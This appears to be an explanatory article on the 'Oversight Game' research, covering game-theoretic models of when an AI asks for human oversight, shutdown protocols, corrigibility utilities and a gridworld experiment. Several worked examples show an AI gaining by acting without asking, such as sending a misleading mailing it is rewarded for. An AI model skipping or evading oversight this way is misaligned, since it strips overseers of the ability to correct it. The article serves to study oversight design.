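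The thresholds suggest that players in the Oversight Game reach ask/oversee more easily, and stay there more reliably, when costs are low. If both players begin by choosing at random, the AI asks about half the time and the human oversees about half the time. Both rates are far above the 0.2% needed to make ask/oversee worthwhile for the other player, so both have a strong reason to move towards it, and occasional random choices won't drive them away. At a cost of 20 the threshold rises to 40%, which leaves a much smaller margin.

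The danger is greater for a pair that starts near play/trust. An owner who has watched the assistant work for a year without trouble may check on it less than once in 500 times. In their summary for general readers, Overman and Bayati mention another way a pair can end up near play/trust, which is that the human stops giving useful responses if the AI asks too often. A perfectly rational owner would ignore requests about harmless folders and still attend to those about irreplaceable ones, but a tired owner may stop reading any of them. Once the AI expects this, it has no reason to ask even about the orders folder.

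### Changing the rules

The simplest remedy, which requires no change to the rules, is for the owner to announce beforehand that she will oversee whenever the proposed deletion has no backup. Asking becomes worthwhile for the AI if it believes there is just over a 0.2% chance that the announcement is true, and once the AI asks, it is in her interest to keep her word.

A promise to oversee everything would also work, but over 1,000 steps the oversight penalty would total 100 before discounting, twice the loss from a single violation. Overman and Bayati assume this promise when they show that the Off-Switch Game is a special case of theirs. They fix the human's choice at "oversee" (q = 1), which rules out the play/trust equilibrium, and they limit the correction to approval or shutdown. Their version also leaves out the original robot's option of switching itself off. With that option, an AI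 that already knew the proposal was harmful wouldn't need to ask.

Another remedy is to let the human choose after she sees the request, as in the Off-Switch Game. Once the AI has asked, overseeing costs her 0.1 and trusting costs her 50, so she oversees. The AI anticipates this and asks, because −0.2 is better than −50. When c_ask and c_over are 30 each, the AI foresees a total cost of 60 and plays instead, so the wasteful version of ask/oversee disappears as well. In general, the AI asks exactly when L is greater than c_ask + c_over.

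Play/trust is still a Nash equilibrium under this order of moves if the human plans to trust even when the AI asks. But under that plan, she would respond to the AI's request by accepting a loss of 50 to save 0.1. Game theorists usually discard equilibria that depend on plans a player would have no reason to carry out.

This remedy requires the owner to be available whenever the AI asks, and the AI has to wait for her answer. But she doesn't have to watch the AI between requests, so the arrangement may demand less of her than constant monitoring does.

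A smaller change, from Tong's later model, is to apply the oversight cost only if the AI asks and the human steps in. Choosing "oversee" then means being willing to check if the AI asks. Tong's model has private information on both sides, but the same rule also works under full information. The next table compares it with the original rule and with a rule that lets the human override an AI that plays. The penalty is again 50 and each cost is 0.1.

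| Rule | Play/trust | Play/oversee | Ask/trust | Ask/oversee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −50 | −50.1 | −50.1 | −0.2 |
| Overseeing costs something only after an ask | −50 | −50 | −50.1 | −0.2 |
| The human can override a play | −50 | −0.1 | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Under Tong's charging rule, play/trust is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If the AI plays, the human does equally well by trusting or overseeing, but if it asks, she does much better by overseeing. Trusting is therefore *weakly dominated*, meaning that the alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Her threshold falls from 0.2% to zero, so she oversees if there is any chance that the AI will ask. The AI still asks only if it expects her to oversee more than 0.2% of the time.

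Which penalty is more realistic depends on the work. Overman and Bayati's reward includes a penalty for being ready to step in, even when no call comes. This fits a guard who must sit at a screen through a quiet night. In Tong's reward, the penalty applies only to calls, which fits an owner who can carry on with her day until her phone rings.

In the last row, the ban on overrides is lifted, so the human can correct a proposal even when the AI plays and no longer needs its cooperation. Overseeing leaves her 49.9 better off whatever the AI does, and asking only loses 0.1. The only equilibrium is play/oversee, which is worth −0.1, better than anything the original rules allow. Lifting the ban would therefore remove both the bad equilibrium and the AI's reason to ask. Overman and Bayati's rule suits systems that people can't stop in time, but a designer who could build a cheap and reliable override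 would do better to build one.

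## Shutdown as the only correction: when the AI's gain cannot hurt the human

Until now, both players in the Oversight Game have received the same reward, so anything that helped the AI also helped the human. In practice, the two may face different penalties or want different things. Overman and Bayati's main theorem gives conditions under which an AI that gains by acting without asking can't make the human worse off, even if the players' rewards differ. They also describe a protocol meant to satisfy one of these conditions, in which shutdown is the only correction.

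### One function for both players' gains

Suppose a theatre uses an AI to write to its subscribers. The AI is about to announce a premiere with the wrong date, and all the manager can do about it is shut the AI down. The mailing is worth −5 to each of them and a shutdown is worth 0. Asking costs the AI 1 and the manager 2, because she is the one it interrupts. Overseeing costs her 1 and the AI nothing. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first:

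| | Manager trusts | Manager oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −5, −5 | −5, −6 |
| **AI asks** | −6, −7 | −1, −3 |

The two payoffs differ in three of the four cells. Even so, one set of numbers records every gain that either player can make alone:

| Potential | Manager trusts | Manager oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −5 | −6 |
| **AI asks** | −6 | −2 |

If the manager oversees and the AI switches from playing to asking, the AI's payoff rises by 4, from −5 to −1, and the potential also rises by 4, from −6 to −2. If the AI asks and the manager switches from trusting to overseeing, her payoff rises by 4, from −7 to −3, and the potential again rises from −6 to −2. In the other two switches, the potential also changes by the same amount as the payoff of the player who switches. A function with this property is called a *potential function*, written Φ (phi).

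Subtracting the potential from a player's payoff leaves a remainder. The AI's remainder is 0 when the manager trusts and 1 when she oversees, whatever the AI does. The manager's remainder is 0 when the AI plays and −1 when it asks, whatever she does. In any two-player game with a potential, each player's remainder depends only on the other player's choice, because when a player switches alone, their payoff and the potential change by the same amount.

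In a Markov potential game, the same is true of policies and values. For every state, there is a function Φ of both policies that changes by exactly as much as a player's value whenever that player alone changes policy. Each value then splits into two parts:

V_AI = Φ + U_AI, where U_AI depends only on the human's policy

V_H = Φ + U_H, where U_H depends only on the AI's policy

Overman and Bayati call U_AI and U_H "dummy terms" because neither player can influence their own term. In a shared-reward game, the players' common value is the potential, and both dummy terms are zero.

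Other examples of Markov potential games are hard to find. *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) notes that few real-world games have been proved to be Markov potential games. Checking a given game is also difficult, except in special cases such as identical payoffs.

### The Local Alignment Theorem

The theorem needs one more condition, the *ask-burden assumption*. It requires that U_H does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing in one state and leaves the rest of its policy unchanged:

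U_H(AI plays in state s) ≥ U_H(AI asks in state s)

The theatre meets this condition, since the manager's remainder is 0 if the AI plays and −1 if it asks.

The Local Alignment Theorem concerns a Markov potential game in which the ask-burden assumption holds. If the AI does at least as well by playing in a state as by asking there, then so does the human. The proof follows what happens when the AI switches from asking to playing while the human's policy stays fixed:

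1. The change in V_AI is the change in Φ plus the change in U_AI.
2. U_AI depends only on the human's policy, so it doesn't change. The change in Φ therefore equals the change in V_AI, which is at least zero by assumption.
3. The change in V_H is the change in Φ plus the change in U_H.
4. The change in Φ is at least zero by line 2, and the change in U_H is at least zero by the ask-burden assumption. V_H therefore doesn't fall.

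Suppose the manager oversees 10% of the time. The AI then gets −5 by playing and −5.5 by asking, so it gains 0.5 by playing. The manager gets −5.1 if the AI plays and −6.6 if it asks, so she gains 1.5 when it plays. Her gain is the AI's 0.5 plus an increase of 1 in her remainder.

The guarantee covers only switches towards autonomy. An AI can still benefit by asking too often while leaving the manager worse off. If she oversees 30% of the time, for example, the AI gains 0.5 by asking and she loses 0.5, because the interruption reduces her payoff more than the AI's.

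The theorem also takes the human's present behaviour as given. If the manager never oversees, the AI gains 1 by playing and she gains 2. They end up in the play/trust equilibrium, and the wrong date goes out. The theorem compares playing with asking a manager who isn't paying attention, not with the best the two could do together.

Overman and Bayati extend the result to a sequence of changes. The AI switches from asking to playing in one state after another, and no switch lowers its value from the starting state. The human's value from the starting state then never falls either. They prove this by applying the theorem at each step. (The theorem measures values from the state where the switch happens, but this makes no difference. Nothing changes until the players reach that state, so the same factor, for delay and for the chance of getting there, scales both players' changes.)

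The human's policy stays fixed throughout the sequence. If both players switch at once, the human can end up worse off even when each switch alone would have helped the player making it. Suppose the manager's penalty for overseeing is 3 instead of 1, and the pair starts at ask/trust, where she gets −7. She would gain 2 by overseeing if the AI kept asking, and the AI would gain 1 by playing if she kept trusting. If both switch, she gets −8, because she takes the penalty for overseeing an AI that has stopped asking.

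### A human who can only stop the AI

Overman and Bayati's *strict-shutdown* protocol is meant to satisfy the ask-burden assumption when the players' rewards differ. It has four conditions:

- **S1.** If the AI asks and the human oversees, the system always shuts down. She can't choose another action.
- **S2.** The AI pays nothing for asking or for being overseen, so its reward depends only on what happens. Shutdown gives both players an outcome reward of 0.
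- **S3.** Being asked costs the human an amount c, which is at least 0, whether she trusts or oversees. Overseeing itself costs her nothing.
- **S4.** Letting the proposal go ahead, with everything that follows from it, is worth at least as much to the human as to the AI.

Call the two values in S4 W_H and W_AI, and let q be the probability that the human oversees. If the AI asks, then with probability q each player gets 0 instead of their W, and the human also pays c. By playing instead, the AI gains q × W_AI and the human gains q × W_H + c. Overman and Bayati subtract one from the other to find the change in the human's dummy term:

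change in U_H = q × (W_H − W_AI) + c

S4 makes the bracket at least zero, so the ask-burden assumption appears to hold.

But the human's dummy term can't depend on q, because q is part of her own policy and the dummy term is by definition the part of her value that her policy can't affect. Yet the formula gives c if she never oversees, and c + 3 if she always oversees and W_H exceeds W_AI by 3. A potential is therefore possible only if W_H and W_AI are exactly equal, while S4 allows an inequality. Overman and Bayati's proof begins by splitting the values into a potential and dummy terms, so it assumes the potential that the theorem needs.

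The protocol still protects the human, and the proof is shorter and doesn't use a potential. Suppose the AI does at least as well by playing, so that q × W_AI is at least zero. If q is 0, the human saves c. If q is positive, W_AI must be at least zero. By S4, W_H is then at least zero, and so is the human's gain, q × W_H + c. The proof would also work with a weaker S4 that only required the human to prefer that the AI keep running whenever the AI prefers it.

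S4 is demanding when the task has many steps, because W_H includes the cost of later questions and W_AI doesn't. Suppose the outcomes of everything the theatre's AI will do from now on are worth 1 to each player. The AI will also ask twice more, at a cost of 3 to the manager each time, and she will let both proposals through. Ignoring discounting, W_AI is 1 and W_H is 1 − 6 = −5. If she is about to oversee, the AI gains 1 by playing, while she gets −5. She would get −3 if she answered this question and shut the AI down, so she prefers shutdown even though they value every outcome equally. To satisfy S4, she would have to value the outcomes more than the AI does, by enough to cover the cost of all the remaining questions.

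### When a potential exists

The one-decision game can show more generally when the theorem's two conditions hold. The following test is not in Overman and Bayati's paper, although it uses only their definitions. Let the correction be worth g_AI more to the AI than the uncorrected proposal, and g_H more to the human. Asking costs them a_AI and a_H. Overseeing costs the human o_H. (Any cost of overseeing to the AI drops out, because the AI pays it whether it plays or asks.)

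Now start at play/trust and go once round the table, changing one player's choice at a time:

| Change | Who switches | That player's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Play/trust to ask/trust | AI | −a_AI |
| Ask/trust to ask/oversee | Human | g_H − o_H |
| Ask/oversee to play/oversee | AI | a_AI − g_AI |
| Play/oversee to play/trust | Human | o_H |
| **Total** | | **g_H − g_AI** |

If a potential exists, it changes by each of these amounts in turn. Because the walk ends where it began, the changes must sum to zero, so both players must gain equally from the correction. Under strict shutdown, the correction is worth −W_AI to the AI and −W_H to the human relative to the proposal, which again gives W_H = W_AI.

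Equal gains are also enough. If g is the common gain, the potential is 0 at play/trust, −a_AI at ask/trust, −o_H at play/oversee and g − a_AI − o_H at ask/oversee. Subtracting the potential from the human's payoffs leaves 0 if the AI plays and a_AI − a_H if it asks. The ask-burden assumption then requires a_H ≥ a_AI, so being asked must lower the human's payoff at least as much as asking lowers the AI's.

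The assumption fails if asking lowers the AI's payoff at all, even when the human doesn't mind being asked. Overman and Bayati explain it differently. They say it rules out a human who benefits from being asked more often regardless of the outcome, and they find that natural.

For example, suppose the theatre's supplier doesn't want its product to pester customers and penalises the AI by 7 for each question. The manager doesn't mind being asked and loses nothing by overseeing, so she always oversees. The mailing again has the wrong date, and stopping it is worth 5 to both players. Asking gives the AI 5 − 7 = −2 relative to playing, so if it plays, it gains 2 and the manager loses 5. This game has a potential, which rises by 2 when the AI plays, but the manager's remainder falls by 7.

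Unequal asking costs can do only limited damage. In one decision, the human's gain when the AI plays is the AI's gain plus a_H − a_AI. So if the AI doesn't lose by playing, the human loses at most a_AI − a_H, which is 7 here. If that difference were only 0.1, she would lose at most 0.1.

A disagreement about whether to stop can do more harm. Suppose the next mailing has the right date but falsely claims that only ten seats are left. The AI is rewarded for ticket sales, so the mailing is worth +5 to it. It is worth −10 to the manager, who expects it to lose her subscribers. Shutdown is worth 0 to both, and asking and overseeing carry no penalty. If the manager oversees with probability q, the AI gets 5 by playing and 5 × (1 − q) by asking. It therefore never gains by asking, and it does strictly better by playing if q > 0. If she would have stopped the mailing, the AI gains 5 by playing and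 she loses 10.

The theorem doesn't apply to this game, because the correction is worth −5 to the AI and +10 to the manager. The gains around the payoff table add up to 15 rather than zero, so the game has no potential function. Reducing the penalty for asking questions wouldn't help, since there is already no penalty.

Over many steps, the same test applies to whole policies instead of single choices. Unequal costs can then also prevent the game from having a potential, although they never do so in a single decision. If the AI plays today, the process may move to states where the human has to oversee more often, at a cost the AI doesn't share.

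### Players who almost agree

Overman and Bayati give two weaker guarantees for games that miss these conditions. One assumes that the players' values never differ by more than δ (delta), whatever the AI's policy. If the AI then gains more than 2δ by playing instead of asking, the human gains as well. Suppose δ is 3 and the AI's value rises from 10 to 17. The human's value was at most 13 before the switch and is at least 14 after it. Overman and Bayati's proof uses the potential, but this subtraction works in any game. If the AI's gain is smaller than 2δ, the human may lose. For the misleading mailing, δ is at least 15, so the AI would have to gain more than 30 for the guarantee to apply.

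The other guarantee concerns what Guo and colleagues call a perturbed Markov team game. Each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part that is never larger than κ (kappa) in either direction at any step. If the AI does at least as well by playing, the human's loss is at most

4κ / (1 − γ)

With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.4 / 0.01 = 40.

A small private reward can lead to a large loss because it accumulates over time. A private reward of 0.1 at every step has a total discounted value of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, so each player's value lies within 10 of the shared value, both before and after the AI's switch. In the worst case, the shared value falls by 20 while the AI's private total rises from −10 to +10, which leaves the AI's value unchanged. The human's private total falls from +10 to −10 at the same time, so she loses 40 in all.

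A loss this large could happen only if a single choice by the AI moved both players' private rewards from one extreme to the other at every later step, so the loss will usually be much smaller. But a bound of 40 is a weak guarantee when the penalty for a safety violation is 50. It doesn't rule out a violation 23 steps from now, whose discounted penalty is 39.7. In Overman and Bayati's experiment with unequal costs, κ is 0.5, and the bound at the same discount factor is 200, equal to the penalty for four immediate violations.

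Guo and colleagues measure how far a game is from having a potential. They prove that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a function that matches each player's gains to within α (alpha), where α = 0 means an exact potential. A pair of policies that maximises this function is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = α. For the perturbed team game, they prove that α is at most 2κ / (1 − γ)², which is 2,000 with these numbers. They note that such bounds can be loose, and their numerical estimates grew much more slowly than the bound as γ increased. A step in Overman and Bayati's proof gives 2κ / (1 − γ), or 20, for the same gap.

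### Conditions as design specifications

Overman and Bayati respond to the objection that few real situations meet these conditions by arguing that designers can create them. They treat the conditions as specifications for the oversight interface, and write in their summary for general readers that they design the rewards so that cooperation is "the natural outcome".

This deals with the supplier's penalty of 7, which the supplier can remove, but only partly with the misleading mailing. Designers can leave ticket sales out of the oversight layer's reward, but they also need to include the manager's loss. If their list of unsafe actions includes false claims to subscribers, both players lose when the mailing goes out, and the AI has a reason to ask. If the designers didn't think to list such claims, the layer's reward is the same whether or not the mailing goes out, and the AI plays to save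 the cost of asking. The theorem still holds in that case, because "the human's value" in it means the reward the designers wrote down for her, which doesn't include the loss.

Giving both players the same reward is the safest way to meet the specification, but it makes the theorem trivial. In a single decision, the theorem also holds when costs are somewhat unequal, provided that the players agree on how much the correction is worth.

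### Rewarding the AI for waiting

An AI can also accept shutdown while disagreeing about its value, if its designers reward waiting heavily enough. This is the approach of Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, who gives the AI five separate utilities in order of priority:

1. waiting for the human's decision
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding actions that close off future options
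5. doing the task

The AI maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that the lower priorities can't outweigh the higher ones.

Nayebi separates the utilities because of an impossibility result. In the environments it covers, an AI can shut itself down for a reward of 0, or tamper with its reward so that it receives a constant more than twice as large as anything it could otherwise earn. Its reward is also positive in some states that humans consider catastrophic. Nayebi proves that no single reward function makes an AI meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility across all these environments. The shared reward in the Oversight Game is also a single reward. The game's AI can only play or ask, so it can't decide to tamper by itself, but the base policy might propose an action that tampers with the reward.

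The guarantee for a single round comes from simple arithmetic. The AI can act, wait for the human or switch itself off, and its first utility is +1 for waiting and −1 for anything else. Waiting therefore puts it ahead by twice the first weight, w₁. Against this, truthfulness can vary by 2, caution by 1, and the task by 2B, where B is the most that the task can be worth in either direction. (The switch-keeping utility is the same for every option in Nayebi's one-round game.) Waiting is always best if

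w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B × w₅

In the misleading mailing example, B = 10 and the weights are 1 for the task, 21 for caution and 22 for truthfulness, so the first weight must be above 22 + 10.5 + 10 = 42.5. At 43, waiting puts the AI 86 ahead on its first utility, and the mailing is worth only 5. The AI waits and lets the manager stop it, although it would still have preferred to send the mailing. In the one-decision game above, a first weight this large amounts to a large negative cost of asking, so the AI never gains by playing, whether or not a potential exists.

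Nayebi proves that this holds whatever each side can observe and however often the human errs. If the AI has learned the utilities imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the probability of a failure is at most a constant times the total error. The constant is larger when the weights only just satisfy the conditions, so a first weight of 43 would leave little room for error.

The drawback is that the AI waits every time, even before a mailing that nobody could object to. The Oversight Game penalizes questions to avoid this. Waiting also doesn't ensure a good result, since the manager may approve the misleading mailing. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other.

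Nayebi adds two assumptions to guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average. Shutdown must not be harmful on average, and the human must be vigilant, meaning she switches the AI off whenever stopping is better given what she knows. A manager who has to approve every mailing the theatre sends may find it hard to stay that vigilant.

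## A gridworld with lava: the least oversight that keeps the AI safe

Unlike Nayebi's AI, which always waits, the AI in the Oversight Game has to learn when asking is worthwhile. Overman and Bayati tested whether two learning programs could do this in Lavaland, a small simulated world where both players again receive the same reward.

### An AI that has never met lava

Lavaland is a grid of 10 by 12 cells. The AI starts in one corner and has to reach a goal in the opposite corner, which gives a reward of 10. Each step reduces the total reward by 0.1 on the dirt corridors, which form an H, and by 0.2 on the grass around them. The base policy was trained by trial and error over 5,000 attempts and takes an efficient route along the dirt.

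Overman and Bayati then froze the base policy and put lava in three places that block the corridors. The policy had not learned to avoid lava during training, so without oversight it walks through all three.

With the oversight layer in place, the base policy proposes a move at every step. If the AI asks and the "human" (a second learning program) oversees, a random move that doesn't enter lava replaces the proposal. The human represents a supervisor who is worse at the task than the AI, because it can recognise danger but doesn't know the way to the goal. The penalties are again 50 for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, plus 0.05 for every step. The players get no reward for reaching the goal, so only the step penalty gives them a reason to hurry.

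Because the corrections are random, the last cell before the lava isn't always the best place for the AI to ask. Suppose a random move from that cell gets the AI around the lava one time in four, and otherwise the base policy brings it back to the same cell. Getting past the lava then takes four corrections on average, for a total penalty of 0.8. If a random move two cells earlier works half the time, asking there takes two corrections on average, for a penalty of 0.4. The players therefore have to learn where a random correction is likely to help, as well as where the lava is.

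### The safe pair with the least oversight

A pair of policies is safe if an AI that begins in the starting cell has zero probability of ever carrying out an unsafe move. Lavaland has at least one safe pair, because the AI never enters lava if it always asks and the human always oversees, although it wanders at random. Among the safe pairs, Overman and Bayati choose the one with the lowest expected total of discounted penalties for asking and overseeing.

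The Oversight Game proves that this pair is a Nash equilibrium among safe policies, so neither player can raise the shared value by a change that keeps the pair safe. A safe pair never incurs the penalty for violations, so its value is minus its total oversight. Raising the value would therefore require a safe pair with less oversight, but this pair has the least by definition.

A player may still gain by making the pair unsafe. Suppose the base policy is partly random and steps into lava from a certain cell one time in a thousand. If the AI stops asking there, it avoids the 0.1 penalty for asking but adds an expected lava penalty of 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, so both players gain 0.05. The pair in the theorem still asks in that cell because "safe" means no risk at all. The theorem doesn't compare this pair with one in which the AI stops asking, but a learning program could still make that change.

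The experiment also differs slightly from the theorem because its step penalty applies to safe pairs too. The players lose 0.2 for each correction, as much as for four steps, so the best safe pair in Lavaland would include an extra correction if it saved more than four steps.

### What corrections cost the task

A safe AI that never gets anywhere would be useless, so Overman and Bayati also bound the loss on the original task. They assume that each correction is nearly as good as the move it replaces. More precisely, making the corrected move and following the base policy afterwards must be worth at most ε less than following the base policy all along. The total loss is then at most

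ε / (1 − γ)

This is the total loss from a correction at every step forever: ε + γε + γ²ε + … With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the sum is 10, equal to the reward for reaching the goal.

In Lavaland, ε is probably larger. A random correction that sends the AI one cell back along the dirt wastes two steps, which reduces the total reward by about 0.2, not counting the effect of reaching the goal later. The bound is then about 20, twice the reward for reaching the goal.

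The same proof gives a more useful bound if we count only the corrections that happen. Five corrections with ε = 0.2 can lower task performance by at most 1 in total. The guarantee is therefore reasonable for an AI that rarely needs help but almost useless for one that always does. Overman and Bayati point out that if the correction is a shutdown, the bound applies only where stopping is almost as good as continuing.

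### How large the penalty must be

A large enough penalty for entering lava should make the restriction to safe policies unnecessary, because no unsafe pair could then be the best. Overman and Bayati prove a theorem to this effect in an appendix. They assume a margin η (eta), meaning that every pair that isn't safe has a probability of at least η of committing a violation at some point. If

L > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η)

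then every pair with the highest possible shared value is safe, and it has the least oversight of all safe pairs. Like any best pair in a shared-reward game, it is also an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

The proof compares the worst safe pair with the best unsafe one. A safe pair loses at most 0.2 per step, or 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20 in total. An unsafe pair is supposed to lose at least Lη. With L = 50, Lη exceeds 20 only if η is above 0.4, so the Lavaland penalty meets the condition only if every unsafe pair commits a violation more than 40% of the time.

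Two steps in this argument seem to fail. The checks below, and the repair that follows them, are not in Overman and Bayati's paper.

The first problem is that the proof ignores discounting. It counts a violation at its full weight of 50 whenever it happens, but the players' value multiplies that penalty by 0.99 for every step of delay. Suppose a single correction at the start lowers the players' value by 0.2 and puts the AI permanently on a safe route. Without it, the AI is certain to enter lava at step 600, when no correction can help. The discounted penalty is 50 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.12. Players who never randomise then have a margin of 1, and a penalty of 50 easily exceeds the required 20. Yet the unsafe pair is better, because it lowers the value by 0.12 instead of 0.2.

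The margin is also a problem because players can randomise. If a safe pair visits a cell next to the lava once, and the AI asks there with probability 0.999 instead of 1, the pair becomes unsafe but enters the lava only one time in a thousand. Moving the probability closer to 1 makes the risk as small as we like, so no positive η works as a margin for every unsafe pair.

The margin can still hold if the dangerous state keeps recurring forever, because even a rare slip is then certain to happen eventually. But the slip usually comes late, so the discounting problem returns. With a 0.001 chance of a violation at every step, the expected discounted penalty is 50 × 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, whereas the proof would give 50 or more.

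Both problems disappear if η is defined as the smallest expected discounted number of violations over all unsafe pairs that never randomise. A finite game has finitely many such pairs, so η is above zero. Overman and Bayati's inequality then guarantees that no such pair can be the best.

The guarantee also covers pairs that randomise. In a best pair, a player randomises only between equally good choices, so we can replace the random choices with fixed ones, one player at a time, without lowering the value. If the original pair sometimes entered lava, we could pick the fixed choices that lead there and get an unsafe pair that is just as good but doesn't randomise, which the inequality rules out. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) replace random choices in much the same way in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* to prove that every Markov potential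 game has an equilibrium without randomness.

So if a safe pair exists, some finite penalty is large enough, but it is harder to say whether 50 is. With the new definition, even a certain violation counts for less than 0.4 if it is more than 91 steps away. Random corrections also create rare accidents. For example, a pair that is unsafe only in a cell the AI reaches after three unlucky corrections in a row, each with probability 1/3, enters the lava less than 4% of the time.

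But the condition is stricter than necessary, because the figure of 20 is for a safe pair that asks and oversees forever. If a safe pair needs only five corrections on average, it loses at most 1 on oversight. Leaving the step penalty aside, η then only has to exceed 0.02.

### Two players who learn separately

Even if the best pair of policies is safe, the players still have to find it. In Lavaland, each player's policy is a table with one adjustable number for each choice in each cell. A *softmax* formula turns these numbers into probabilities, giving choices with larger numbers higher probabilities and never giving any choice a probability of exactly zero.

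Overman and Bayati trained both tables by *independent policy gradient*. The players run a batch of episodes, and then each adjusts its own numbers in the direction that raises its own value, treating the other player as part of the environment. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, give the size of the push on choice a in state s:

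push = d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) measures how often the players visit state s, and π(a|s) is the current probability that the player chooses a in that state. A(s, a) is how much better a does than the player's average behaviour in s, given what the other player currently does.

In a Markov potential game, when a player adjusts its policy to improve its own payoff, it also raises a potential function shared by all players. Two players who improve separately therefore raise the same function. Leonardos and colleagues use this to prove that the pair comes within ε of a Nash equilibrium after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². If the players estimate their adjustments from sampled episodes, as they do in Lavaland, the number is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies it by 64.

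The hill can have several peaks, and Leonardos and colleagues note that the players are guaranteed only to reach some point where the climb can stop, which may not be the highest. Both theorems therefore allow the players to end up at play/trust, with the AI walking through the lava.

Overman and Bayati write that the method is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in Lavaland, but the existing proofs don't quite cover their set-up. Leonardos and colleagues prove their result for players who adjust probabilities directly, and leave softmax to future work. Zhang and colleagues cover softmax, but they assume that the players have some chance of visiting every state however they play. In Lavaland the AI always starts in the same corner, and if nobody corrects it, it visits only the cells on its usual route.

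The experiment also used a larger learning rate than the theory allows. For two players and γ = 0.99, the theorem for softmax requires a learning rate of at most about 0.00000008, even with rewards between 0 and 1. Overman and Bayati used 0.003, which is 36,000 times larger. This is normal practice, and Leonardos and colleagues also reached an equilibrium with much larger learning rates than their theorem allows. But it means the theorems don't guarantee the success in Lavaland, which is an experimental finding.

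Softmax learners can also stall before they reach any equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues tested them on a single-state game with a shared reward, where both players started with equal probabilities for all choices. One version of the method spent about 300 iterations in a region where the gradient was nearly zero, although a player could still have gained by changing its policy.

### What the players learned

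Training ran for 5,000 iterations of 32 episodes each. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within the first 2,500 iterations. Both players began by intervening on about half of all steps and ended at 28.2%. Away from danger, the AI usually chose to play and the human usually chose to trust.

On the route Overman and Bayati describe, the first correction comes at the third step, well before the lava. It moves the AI right, onto the grass, which opens a safe way around the lava. Two later corrections send it down and then left. The base policy turns it back right, and a final correction puts it on course for the goal.

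Overman and Bayati measured these rates in batches of 50 test episodes, with each player always taking its more probable choice. The trained policies still randomise, so they keep a small chance of playing next to lava. Fifty episodes without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, although the repeated zeros later in training make a rate that high unlikely.

We also don't know how close 28.2% is to the least possible oversight. Lavaland has only 120 cells and four combinations of choices in each, so an ordinary planning program that controlled both players could compute the best pair of policies exactly. Overman and Bayati don't report a comparison with that optimum.

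Training was not safe, because the players learned to avoid lava by entering it. The violation rate took up to 80,000 episodes to reach zero. This is harmless in a simulation, but a real human and AI would need to learn somewhere that mistakes don't matter.

### Why they avoided the unsafe equilibrium

The players probably didn't settle on play/trust because both started far above the 0.2% threshold. The calculation below applies Zhang and colleagues' formula to a single cell where the base policy is about to enter lava. It uses the same starting rate for both players and leaves out the visiting frequency, the discount factor and everything that happens afterwards.

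| Starting rate of asking and overseeing | What the AI gains by asking | Push towards asking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24.9 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | −0.05 | −0.00005 |

At 50%, the push is strong and in the right direction. At 1%, it is still in the right direction but about 1,500 times weaker, because the AI rarely asks and the human rarely responds when it does. Below 0.2%, the push reverses, and the players drift further towards play/trust.

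The same calculation explains why violations disappeared early in learning, while needless questions declined slowly. In a safe cell, asking loses only 0.1, so at 50% the push towards playing is 0.025, about 250 times weaker than the push towards asking next to lava.

Overman and Bayati also gave the players a small bonus, with a weight of 0.01, for keeping their choices random. If the bonus counts in the same units as the reward, it adds about 0.07 to the incentive to ask when the AI asks 0.1% of the time, which outweighs the loss of 0.05 in the last row. The bonus would then have kept some pairs that started slightly too close to play/trust from ending up there.

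The Lavaland experiment did not test a pair of players that starts near play/trust, but the calculation suggests that such a pair would learn very slowly, if at all. A designer could avoid this by starting both players with frequent intervention and letting training reduce it, as happened here.

### When overseeing costs more than asking

Overman and Bayati repeated the experiment with separate penalties for each player. The AI alone lost 0.05 for each question, and the human alone lost 0.5 for each step of overseeing. Both still lost 50 for a violation and 0.05 per step. The players again reached zero violations, but the AI asked on about 40% of steps and the human oversaw only about 32%.

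Theory gave little reason to expect zero violations. Guo and colleagues bound how far such a game can be from having a potential, and for these costs their bound is 10,000. That is about twice the 5,000 or so that a pair would lose by entering lava at every step while always asking and overseeing. A tighter bound of 100 follows from Overman and Bayati's own proof, but this still equals the loss from two immediate violations. The pair more likely avoided violations because the shared penalty is 100 times the larger of the two private costs.

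The difference in costs does not seem to explain the gap between 40% and 32%, although Overman and Bayati attribute the gap to it and conclude that the players' best policies diverge when their costs do. A player who asks or oversees alone incurs a cost and changes nothing, so in an equilibrium without randomness the AI asks in exactly those visited cells where the human oversees, and the two rates are equal.

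The AI asks on 40% of steps and the human oversees on 32%, so on at least 8% of steps the AI asks a human who isn't overseeing. It would gain 0.05 each time by playing instead. The AI probably still asks these needless questions because it hadn't finished learning. Its incentive to drop a needless question was a tenth as strong as the human's incentive to stop needless overseeing. The learning rate also started at a sixth of its value in the first experiment and shrank almost to zero, so training may have ended before the AI stopped asking. The waste is small, and the pair may still be close to an equilibrium, as Overman and Bayati suggest.

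## A smart lock and a guest list: language models in both roles

In Lavaland, each player could keep a table with a separate set of numbers for every grid cell. An assistant that reads email and unlocks doors will meet situations that nobody has listed in advance, so Overman and Bayati replaced the tables with language models in their second experiment. One model plays the AI and another plays the human, and both read a short description of the situation before they choose.

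### From a vague request to a decision problem

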